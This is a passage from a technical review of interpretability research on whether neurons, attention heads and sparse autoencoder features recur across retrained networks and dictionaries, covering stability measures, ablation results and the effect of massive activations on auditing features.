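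$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}.$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. They then ablated units one at a time and measured the rise in loss.

A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of its importance. The rank correlation was 0.095 in a small network that classified handwritten digits and −0.428 in a CIFAR-10 network, where more selective units tended to be less important. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relation. In a 50-layer ImageNet classifier, ablating selective units did no more damage than ablating unselective ones. DeepMind (2018), where the researchers worked, wrote that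 "cat neurons" may be more interpretable but are no more important than other units.

Morcos and colleagues tested only class selectivity, and they warn that selectivity for other features might behave differently. They did not measure recurrence, so their result does not show that recurring neurons are unimportant. It does show that a clear label cannot replace an ablation as a test of a neuron's importance. They also note that earlier work on shrinking networks found that the size of a unit's weights predicts its importance well. In their own networks, weight size was either unrelated or negatively related to selectivity. This is another reason to match recurring and other neurons on weight size before comparing them.

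Persistence is also an unreliable sign of importance. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* reports that selective neurons appear in the first few epochs, when ablating them does real harm, and that many then recede. Those that remain at the end of training seem to be left over from that early phase. Gurnee and colleagues suggest something similar as one possible reason why GPT-2 has so many near-duplicate recurring neurons. A neuron could recur in every network and survive to the end of training because all the networks went through the same early phase, even if removing it would no longer harm any of them.

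Morcos and colleagues also found that networks trained to memorise shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels as more units were removed. The PWCCA study found that memorising networks resemble one another less in their later layers than networks trained on correct labels do. Together, these findings suggest that a network can depend heavily on directions that other networks lack, although neither study tested this for individual directions.

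### Attention heads across retrained networks

An attention head's pattern for a prompt is a table with one row for each token. Each row shows how the head divides its attention between that token and the earlier ones, and its entries add up to 1. Because the rows and columns stand for tokens, patterns from two networks can be compared directly, without first rotating one to match the other.

Bali and colleagues used these patterns to compute a stability score in four steps. They took a head in one network and a head in the same layer of a retrained network, and computed the cosine similarity of their patterns on a prompt. They averaged this similarity over 100 prompts and kept the highest average among all the heads in that layer. Finally, they averaged these best matches over all the retrained networks. For head *i* in network *m*, the score is

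$$S_i^{(m)} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\;\max_j\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\!\left(A_i^{m}(p),\,A_j^{n}(p)\right),$$

where $A_i^m(p)$ is the head's pattern on prompt *p*, $P$ is the set of prompts and $N$ is the number of networks. The score has no threshold, so it does not divide heads into recurring and model-specific ones. A head with best matches of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 in three other networks scores 0.7, as does a head with a match of 0.7 in each.

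Bali and colleagues trained 1,210 networks across 26 architectures. Twenty-four of the architectures were small designs with two, four or eight layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, and one of two training algorithms. Half of these designs had no feed-forward layers, and each was trained 50 times. The other two architectures were versions of GPT-2 Small, each trained five times.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer design, the average score fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. In the eight- and twelve-layer models, the least stable layer was always between 40% and 80% of the way through the network, and deeper models had a wider gap between their most and least stable layers. Allowing matches in any layer raised scores slightly, but the pattern remained.

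These scores include some agreement that would arise by chance. Take one head that always attends to the first token and another that spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far. On a prompt of *n* tokens, their similarity is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n}{n}},$$

which is 0.68 for five tokens and 0.30 for 50, even though the heads behave quite differently. Bali and colleagues found that stability dropped sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens, but part of the drop may be simple arithmetic.

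Similarity among the heads within a layer could also produce some of the dip in the middle layers. Heads in the early and late layers resembled others in their layer more than heads in the middle layers did. If all the heads in a layer have much the same pattern, each is easy to match closely with a head in another network, so a high score may reflect a common pattern rather than the recurrence of a particular head.

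The training algorithm had a large effect on how stable heads were. Bali and colleagues compared Adam with AdamW, a version that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the eight- and twelve-layer models and in all the models without feed-forward layers, with almost no change in how well the models predicted text. This may be because AdamW limits the growth of weights. In all 18 architectures with more than two layers, the layers with larger query weights (which help to determine where a head attends) were less stable, though the correlation ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. Since a setting that hardly affects performance can change which heads recur, recurrence doesn't depend only on the task, and an auditor who retrains a model should use the developer's own settings.

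The residual stream was more stable than the attention heads that write to it. Bali and colleagues measured the stream's stability with a form of CKA and the heads' stability by the similarity of their attention patterns, and these scores are not on the same scale. Chance agreement is also a concern with so few prompts. On 100 samples, two sets of independent noise with 512 dimensions, the width of the smaller models, have a linear CKA of about 0.84. The comparison is consistent with networks reaching similar overall representations through different heads, but it cannot show how much more stable the stream is.

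### Unstable heads in deeper layers

Bali and colleagues also tested each head's importance by zeroing one head at a time in one network of each architecture and measuring the rise in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on the 100 prompts. They correlated this rise with the heads' stability scores within each layer. A negative correlation means that removing a less stable head tends to raise perplexity more.

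Bali and colleagues describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy, with a negative trend across layers, and conclude that unstable heads become more important with depth. In the abstract they apply this to deeper layers in general, but in their plain-language summary for ICML 2026 they limit it to "some deeper layers". The narrower wording fits the evidence better, because each correlation is computed from only 8, 12 or 16 heads. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 in size with 8 heads, or about 0.50 with 16. Small correlations from a single network could easily be noise, though a consistent trend over many layers would count for more. Repeating the ablations on the other 49 networks of each small design would be a much stronger test.

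Redundancy could also explain a negative correlation. A head that resembles others in its layer is easy to match, which raises its stability score. The similar heads can also compensate when it is removed, so the damage is small. Stable heads would then look unimportant because they have substitutes, even if the network relies on what they do.

### Comparing the two results

The two studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the answer.

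| | Nandan and colleagues | Bali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Feed-forward neuron | Attention head |
| Measure of recurrence | Excess correlation above a threshold | Average similarity to the best match |
| Allowance for chance | Rotated neurons | None |
| What they removed | All recurring neurons, together or layer by layer | One head at a time |
| Comparison | All other neurons, according to the description | Other heads in the same layer |
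| Measure of damage | Loss and Kullback–Leibler divergence | Perplexity |

Both results could be right, even for the same network, because the studies removed different things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five recurring units carry the same feature. Removing any one of them raises the loss by 0.01, because the other four compensate, but removing all five raises it by 1. Removing a sixth unit, which has no match in other networks and no substitute in its own, raises the loss by 0.2. That is 20 times the effect of removing one recurring unit, but a fifth of the effect of removing all five.

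Using either result to rank features for auditing would be risky. Nandan and colleagues provide evidence that recurring neurons matter as a group in GPT-2 Small, but an auditor examining features one by one needs to know whether a particular recurring neuron matters more than a particular model-specific one. Bali and colleagues removed units individually, but their correlations are too weak to justify auditing unstable heads first. Their study still gives an auditor a reason not to dismiss a head just because it has no close match in other networks. They compared only finished networks, so their study provides no second test of the 80% figure for persistence.

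A better experiment would match recurring and model-specific units on weight size as well as on layer and activity, then remove them one at a time and in groups. It would need no new training runs, because Bali and colleagues have published the weights of all their networks.

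## Dictionary features that reappear when the dictionary is retrained

In the studies of neurons and attention heads, researchers retrained the network itself. Other researchers keep one network fixed and train several SAEs with different seeds on its activations. This tests whether the SAEs find the same features each time, not whether separately trained networks learn the same features.

### Recurrence rates from 30% to 93%

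Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. They paired the features one to one by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, then again by that of their encoder directions, the rows of $W_{enc}$ that determine when a feature is active. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing. By this criterion, 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

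Chance matches are much less of a problem here than with neurons. In Pythia-160M, which has a width of 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given feature would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 with it.

With nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had good labels. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in another dictionary responded to characters inside longer words, and the two directions had a cosine of 0.10. An auditor who reads a single dictionary will therefore miss some readable features.

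Features reappear at much higher rates in much smaller dictionaries. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used a dictionary of 15 features to classify the sentences a reasoning model writes as it works through a problem. They trained this dictionary five times, and on average 14 of the 15 features matched. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, retrained dictionaries of three sizes on a Gemini embedding model, which turns a whole text into a single vector.

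| Source | Network | Features in the dictionary | Share matched in a retrained dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 15 | 93.3% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding model | 512 | 91.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding model | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding model | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
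| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

Dictionary size explains part of this spread. When Paulo and Belrose changed only the number of features, larger dictionaries overlapped less. Song and colleagues reproduced the problem with artificial data whose true features they knew. With 80 true features and room for 160, the dictionaries recovered the true features well (an average similarity of 0.95) but agreed less with each other (0.77), because each run could fill the spare places differently. With 800 true features and room for only 80, agreement fell to 0.60.

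The number of matched features can rise even as their share of the dictionary falls. The percentages for the embedding model correspond to 470, 3,564 and 17,856 matched features, so the largest of the three dictionaries gives an auditor five times as many recurring features as the middle one. It also has nearly 15,000 unmatched features, compared with about 500 in the middle one.

Overlap also depends on how many features are active at once. Many of these SAEs are TopK SAEs, which keep the *k* largest feature strengths for each input and set the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap at higher *k*. Peng and colleagues doubled *k* between their middle and largest dictionaries, so dictionary size may not account for the whole drop from 87.0% to 54.5%.

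Dictionaries also become more reproducible with more training data, long after they reconstruct well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features with a strict match rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction at 5 million tokens was already close to that of the 500-million-token SAE, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show that a dictionary's features will recur.

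Researchers disagree about which type of SAE is most reproducible. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs that penalise the sum of activation strengths than between TopK SAEs. Song and colleagues found the reverse on Pythia-160M after tuning each type for consistency. Their SAEs with the penalty contained many rarely active features, which tend to match poorly.

Some of the spread comes from how researchers count matches. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three figures for the same pair of dictionaries: the average similarity of each feature to its closest counterpart, the share of features for which that similarity is above 0.7, and the share that meet Paulo and Belrose's stricter test.

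Most of these rates probably overestimate the share of features that would survive a completely new training run. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs are easier to match when they are trained on the data in the same order. Their SAEs were trained this way, as were those of Paulo and Belrose.

### Persistence across dictionary sizes

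Peng and colleagues also asked whether features in a small dictionary reappear in larger ones. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, and called a feature persistent if it had a match in every larger dictionary. In the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 72.6% of features were persistent for the Gemini model and 69.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron model.

They explain this with a theory in which every activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a long fixed list. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom *i* is active. For a dictionary of size *m*, let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the *m* most common. They prove that a well-trained dictionary with a suitable limit on active features contains a close approximation of atom *i* whenever

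$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on *m*. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and rarer atoms pass the test, while those that had already passed stay in. A larger dictionary should therefore add features to the common ones instead of replacing them.

The data roughly fit this prediction. In dictionaries with 16,384 to 65,536 features, a randomly chosen persistent feature was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time. But the theorem guarantees much less than 70% persistence. If the atoms' frequencies are inversely proportional to the square of their rank, the number of guaranteed atoms grows only with the square root of *m*, so a dictionary 100 times as large is guaranteed only ten times as many. The results also don't prove that atoms exist, since SAE training favours common features whether or not they do.

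A feature that reliably recurs when a dictionary is retrained at the same size can still be missing from a larger one. In the 512-feature Gemini dictionary, 470 features had a match when the researchers retrained a dictionary of the same size, but only 303 had a match in every larger one. At least 167 features, about a third of the dictionary, therefore had a match at the same size but not in every larger dictionary.

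Some recurring features may combine different subjects because a small dictionary has limited space. One feature in the 4,096-feature dictionary responded to the word "transform", to electrical transformers and to the Transformers film franchise. The largest dictionary had separate features for these. If small dictionaries merge the same subjects across runs, the combined feature will pass a recurrence test even though it is a poor unit to audit.

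Broad features can also lose coverage and regain it as dictionaries get larger. The 512-feature dictionary had a feature for words beginning with "a" that covered 96% of the words beginning with "ab". In the 2,048-feature dictionary, the corresponding feature covered only 24% of them, because a separate "ab" feature covered most of the rest. In the largest dictionary, the general feature's coverage rose back to 95%. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use more features at once, so the limit on active features probably caused it.

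### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

The most detailed study of retrained dictionaries gives every feature its own recurrence rate. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. Each had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time, and saw a billion tokens in the same order as the others. The researchers took one SAE as the anchor and calculated, for each of its features, the share of the other 95 that contained a similar decoder direction:

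$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\!\left\{\max_j \cos\!\left(\mathbf{a}_i^{(0)},\,\mathbf{a}_j^{(s)}\right)\ge 0.7\right\}.$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_i^{(0)}$ is the decoder direction of feature *i* in the anchor, $\mathbf{a}_j^{(s)}$ is that of feature *j* in SAE *s*, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The formula uses free assignment, but one-to-one matching gave almost the same set of matches.

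The reappearance probabilities had two peaks, with relatively few features near the middle. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it came back in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it came back in at most 5%. About 52% of the features were stable and about 10% were unstable. The average probability was about 0.75, so the same 96 dictionaries could be summarized by a rate of 75% (the average match with one other run) or 52% (the share of features found in nearly every run).

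Two or three runs are too few to estimate a feature's reappearance probability. A feature with a probability of 0.75 has a 56% chance of appearing in both of two further runs, which would make it look perfectly reliable.

Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The share also varied by layer. It was 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2 and 3% at layer 10.

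Retraining the dictionary also revealed a difference between trained and random networks that label accuracy did not. Heap and colleagues found that features from randomised networks can have labels as accurate as those from trained ones. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and again got many accurate labels, but the share of features that reappeared when the SAE was retrained fell sharply. Since few SAE features of random networks recur even when the network stays the same, it is doubtful that many would recur across networks.

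### What stable features contribute

To test the importance of stable and unstable features, Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of each from the SAE's reconstruction. Unstable features are active on fewer tokens than stable ones (0.18% on average, compared with 0.44%) and less often activate strongly, so the researchers removed 4*N* unstable features for every *N* stable ones. They drew ten random groups of each size.

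They first measured explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures:

$$\text{EV} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{-M}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|^2},$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{-M}$ is the reconstruction without the removed features *M*, and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation. They then put the reduced reconstruction in place of GPT-2's own activation at layer 7, let the network finish its prediction and measured the next-token loss.

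Removing unstable features barely changed the explained variance and raised the loss only modestly. Removing far fewer stable features hurt both measures much more. Activation frequency cannot explain this difference, because four unstable features are together active about 1.6 times as often as one stable feature. Based on frequency alone, removing the unstable features should, if anything, have done more damage.

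This comparison is better controlled than the neuron ablations of Nandan and colleagues, because the group sizes are known and the unstable group contains only features that almost never recur. However, part of the result probably follows from how SAEs are trained. Training rewards good reconstruction, so it fixes the directions that reconstruction depends on and leaves the others freer to vary with the seed. The experiment also compares averages over random groups, so it doesn't show whether the few features with the largest individual effects are stable.

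Unstable features tend to respond to punctuation, formatting and fragments of words, such as "Tro" at the start of a word, while stable features more often respond to phrases and grammatical roles, such as "so as to" or reflexive pronouns. Among features with reasonably accurate labels, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones. For "phrase", the figures were 4.1% and 32.0%. GPT-5 sorted 100 features into stable and unstable with 88% accuracy from their labels alone.

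A planted trigger can be an odd string of characters that rarely appears in ordinary text, so an auditor who dismisses the unstable features as trivia about spelling could miss it.

### Different directions in the same subspace

As with the rotated pair of neurons earlier, two dictionaries can capture the same information without any of their features matching. Suppose part of a network's activation varies within a plane, and one SAE describes that plane with three directions at 0°, 120° and 240°:

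$$\mathbf{a}_1=(1,\,0),\qquad \mathbf{a}_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad \mathbf{a}_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

A second SAE starts from other weights and settles on 60°, 180° and 300°:

$$\mathbf{b}_1=\left(\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad \mathbf{b}_2=(-1,\,0),\qquad \mathbf{b}_3=\left(\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

Each direction is 60° from its nearest neighbours in the other dictionary, a cosine of 0.5, so none of the six has a match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet both dictionaries can reproduce any point in the plane exactly with at most two features active. For instance, $\mathbf{a}_1=\mathbf{b}_1+\mathbf{b}_3$, so where the first dictionary has one feature active with strength 1, the second has two, each with strength 1. The two runs learned different directions that span the same subspace.

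Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable features arise in this way, a problem they call basis ambiguity. They put the decoder directions of one SAE's unstable features into a matrix $X_s$. From another SAE, *a*, they took the *r* directions that best summarise its own unstable features. The share of $X_s$ that these directions capture is

$$\frac{\|P_a X_s\|_F^2}{\|X_s\|_F^2},$$

where $P_a$ projects onto the subspace from SAE *a*. This share was close to the highest that any *r* directions could achieve, so the subspace had largely returned even though the features had not.

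The real subspace is much larger than a plane. The unstable features occupied an effective 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and the same number of stable features occupied about 620. A random 500-dimensional subspace would capture about 65% of the squared length of a typical direction, so the overlap is much more informative when *r* is small.

An artificial test shows that basis ambiguity can produce unstable features. Gerasimov and colleagues built activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of the features to a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the other 80 almost every time, while those in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. The subspace the SAEs learned for these 20 features was still more similar between runs than chance would predict. The researchers acknowledge that this does not prove that every unstable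 feature in a real model has the same cause.

Basis ambiguity might also create false matches. If many directions crowd into one region, a feature could pass the 0.7 threshold by landing near an unrelated neighbour. Lim and colleagues tested this on Pythia-70M by comparing when matched features were active. The median correlation between a feature and its match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-closest direction. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. Most matches therefore seem genuine, at least in what the features respond to. Basis ambiguity could still explain missing matches, because Lim and colleagues measured the correlation only for features that had a match. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) examines the separate question of whether removing a feature has the same effect on the output as removing its match.

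### What a missing match says about the network

All 96 SAEs took their activations from the same GPT-2, so any information one of them found was available to the other 95. When a feature in one SAE had no match in another, the difference therefore came from the dictionaries. The same failures to match occur when an auditor compares dictionaries from two different networks, but there they look like differences between the networks.

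A missing match may be only weak evidence that a network lacks a feature. Suppose an auditor finds a feature in network A and starts with even odds that network B has it too. If B has it, an SAE trained on B will contain a match with probability *q*, and if B lacks it, there will be no match. If the auditor finds no match, the probability that B lacks the feature is $1/(2-q)$ by Bayes' rule.

| Chance that the SAE contains a match if network B has the feature | Probability that B lacks the feature, given no match |
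|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 0.05 | 0.51 |

With the 30% rate from Llama 3 8B, a missing match raises the auditor's confidence that B lacks the feature only from 50% to 59%. For a feature that is unstable even within one network, a missing match is almost no evidence. Training more SAEs on B helps little in that case, because even if B has the feature, five independent SAEs with a 5% chance each of finding it would all miss it 77% of the time.

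An auditor can reduce the problem in two ways. One is to measure how often features recur between dictionaries trained on the same network, and use that rate as a baseline. If 30% of features match between two networks, and 30% also match between two dictionaries for the same network, the comparison gives no evidence that the networks differ. The other is to measure how well the whole layer of network B predicts the feature's activation, as in the single-feature score *R* described earlier. That score does not depend on how an SAE happened to divide up B's activations.

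### Making dictionaries more reproducible

Pooling features from several runs is the most direct remedy. Gerasimov and colleagues combined the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probabilities. After brief further training, this dictionary had nearly the same explained variance as an ordinary one and far fewer unstable features. Some features became less stable during that training, which suggests that the less reproducible directions help with reconstruction.

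The pooled dictionary also did about as well as an ordinary one on four standard benchmarks, but these were too noisy to provide strong evidence. It scored 0.032 higher on a test of automatic labels and 0.017 higher on a test of how well single features identify concepts, but 0.011 and 0.017 lower on two tests that remove features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) reran such benchmarks on a single unchanged SAE, and only the gain in labels would clearly exceed the noise he found. He advises against using both removal tests, partly because their scores can get worse as an SAE trains.

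Pooling for stability also discards features that appear in only a few runs. An auditor who is more worried about missing something could keep the whole pool, but would then have a longer list to read.

Archetypal SAEs instead restrict the dictionary by tying each direction to archetypes, reference points derived from the training data, so that different runs have less freedom to diverge. Researchers developed them for image models, and Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from them on text. Song and colleagues warn that the restriction may limit what the dictionary can represent.

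Song and colleagues want every paper that uses SAEs to report how consistent its features are. For two dictionaries of *n* features each, they propose the score

$$\text{PW-MCC}=\frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\cos\!\left(\mathbf{a}_i,\,\mathbf{a}'_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. Their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M scored 0.80. This is an average similarity, so it doesn't mean that 80% of the features recurred. A score of 0.80 could come from a dictionary in which every feature has a fairly good match, or from one in which four fifths match perfectly and the rest not at all.

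Similarity also differs greatly between common and rare features, which the average doesn't show. Features active fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had a mean similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most common. Song and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the score by frequency, a breakdown that an auditor looking for rare behaviour would need. They also found that similar directions usually have similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of matched features' labels at 8.3 out of 10 when the cosine was above about 0.58, but only 1.7 when it was below about 0.11.

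Paulo and Belrose are more sceptical. They regard a dictionary as one useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of the features the model truly uses. Song and colleagues reply that even then, a division is more valuable if other researchers can reproduce it.

Consistency alone can be a misleading target. In the GPT-2 experiments, SAEs with a penalty on the sum of strengths had almost no unstable features (0.3%), but explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs with a similar number of active features. Shared starting weights can also make dictionaries look alike. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed, which may partly explain matches between those dictionaries.

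An auditor who cannot retrain the dictionary can still estimate which features would recur, using a method from Lim and colleagues. It relies on six simple statistics from a single dictionary, including how often a feature is active and how much it contributes to reconstruction. The most informative is how close the feature's direction lies to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Contrary to their expectations, features in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones. When comparing a feature that recurred in all the other runs with one that recurred in none, the method ranked the recurring one higher 87% of the time on Pythia-70M, compared with 61% for frequency alone. The same method, not refitted, reached 77% on GPT-2 after the researchers rescaled the statistics to suit that model, but otherwise did worse than chance.

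## Why the features with the largest measured effect may fail to reappear

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that, in five language models, the 50 features with the largest ablation effects recurred at a rate of 5% to 11%, compared with 47% to 63% for the whole dictionary. An auditor therefore can't assume that the most important features are also the most reproducible, even though Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features mattered more than unstable ones when they masked random groups of features in a GPT-2 dictionary.

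### The fifty most important features

Delisle and Tan kept each network fixed and retrained only the dictionary. They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active features on the middle layers of ten models, usually from five seeds. They matched decoder directions at the same 0.7 threshold as Gerasimov and colleagues. To measure importance, they removed one feature at a time from the SAE's reconstruction and recorded the rise in the network's loss.

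The table gives their results for nine of the models, based on a ranking of every active feature. With this ranking, the five worst-affected models range from 4% to 13%, a slightly wider range than the headline figure.

| Model | Variance along the first principal component | Recurrence, all features | Recurrence, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 46.6% | 5.5% |
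| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 66.2% | 39.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 62.9% | 6.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 62.4% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 49.0% | 13.0% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 47.0% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 58.1% | 87.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 58.1% | 92.0% |

Only features at the very top of the importance ranking rarely recur. In GPT-2, 5.5% of the top 50 features recur, but 60.1% of the top 300 do, so features ranked 51 to 300 recur about 71% of the time. Across all features, the rank correlation between importance and recurrence is weakly positive in every model, between +0.11 and +0.19. But anyone who uses an importance ranking starts at the top, and so looks first at the features that rarely recur.

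### A few very large numbers

The explanation starts with a few enormous numbers in the output of a language model's layers, which Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In Llama 2 7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 numbers per layer, of which at most four are massive. The largest is around 2,000, about 10,000 times the median. The massive values always occur in the same two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In GPT-2 they occur only at the first token.

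These values hardly depend on the text, and the network uses them as constants. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four massive activations to zero, Llama 2's average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. Accuracy did not change when they set the activations to their usual averages instead. The constants also draw attention to the tokens that carry them, which helps attention heads turn off in the way described earlier.

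Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that one or two early layers add the large values to the residual stream, where they stay until a late layer adds nearly equal values of the opposite sign. The affected coordinates rise together in almost fixed ratios, so the massive activations lie along roughly one direction.

That direction then dominates any measure based on squared size. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that if one token's activation vector has squared length *M*, and the squared lengths of all the others add up to *R*, a single direction must account for at least *M*/(*M* + *R*) of the total squared length. Variance works similarly. If 1% of tokens have a value of 1,000 along some direction and the rest have 0, the variance along it is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000², or 9,900.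 If all the other directions together have a variance of 300, this direction accounts for 97% of the total, about as much as in GPT-2.

### Two features that cancel

A TopK SAE can rebuild this dominant direction in many ways. Take a case with two dimensions, in which the dominant direction is the horizontal axis and the activation is (56, 0). One SAE might have a feature with direction (1, 0), active with strength 56. Another might have two features,

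$$\mathbf{d}_+=(0.28,\ 0.96),\qquad \mathbf{d}_-=(0.28,\ -0.96),$$

each active with strength 100:

$$100\,\mathbf{d}_+ + 100\,\mathbf{d}_- = (28,\ 96)+(28,\ -96)=(56,\ 0).$$

Both reconstructions are exact. TopK limits how many features are active but not how strong they are, so training does not favor either solution, provided both fit within the limit. Yet the direction (1, 0) has a cosine similarity of only 0.28 with each of the other two, so none of the three features has a match.

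A real layer has hundreds more dimensions in which features can cancel. A third SAE could use (0.28, 0, 0.96) and (0.28, 0, −0.96), whose cosine similarities with the second SAE's features are only about 0.08 in size.

Ablation gives misleading results for the cancelling pair:

| What the researcher removes | What is left | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| The single feature (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 56 |
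| $\mathbf{d}_+$ and $\mathbf{d}_-$ together | (0, 0) | 56 |
| $\mathbf{d}_+$ alone | (28, −96) | 100 |
| Only the vertical part of $\mathbf{d}_+$ | (56, −96) | 96 |

Removing one feature of the pair causes a larger error than removing both, because the remaining partner leaves 96 units of activation in a direction where the network had none. Most of the error comes from this leftover activation, which makes the removed feature look very important.

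Delisle and Tan call features like $\mathbf{d}_+$ and $\mathbf{d}_-$ tiles. They found 38 to 106 tiles in each model's dictionary, with a recurrence rate between 0% and 2.6%. Tiles' share of the total measured importance was 2 to 66 times their share of the features. In GPT-2, on tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active features pointed at least slightly towards the dominant direction. Five of the ten dictionaries had features almost parallel to that direction, like (1, 0) in the example, and these recurred in every run.

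Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in many separately developed models, so the dominant direction itself is not an artifact of the SAE. But retraining the SAE changes which features represent these activations.

### Tests of the explanation

If broken cancellation causes the damage, removing only the part of a feature perpendicular to the dominant direction should do nearly as much harm as removing the whole feature. In GPT-2, Qwen and two Pythia models, removing only this part reproduced 88% to 100% of the average effect of removing a top-50 feature.

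GPT-2 also shows the inflation directly. The rises in loss from removing each of the top 50 features on its own add up to 4.83, but removing 455 features that lean towards the dominant direction all at once raised the loss by only 2.39. Qwen fits this pattern less well, since removing its top 50 features together raised the loss by 5.65, about the same as the sum of their separate effects (5.50).

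In the two-dimensional example, the strengths of the cancelling pair add up to 200, while the aligned feature needs a strength of only 56. Penalizing the sum of strengths during SAE training should therefore discourage cancelling pairs. As another test, Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, and recurrence among the top 50 features rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The number of active features and reconstruction quality changed by less than 1%.

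This strongly supports the idea that the freedom TopK allows is the cause, but the penalty did not replace the tiles with a single aligned feature, as the example suggests it would. The number of features at intermediate angles to the dominant direction rose from 65 to 1,307, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. However, 72% of them now recurred, up from 3%. The penalty seems to have made different runs converge on similar combinations.

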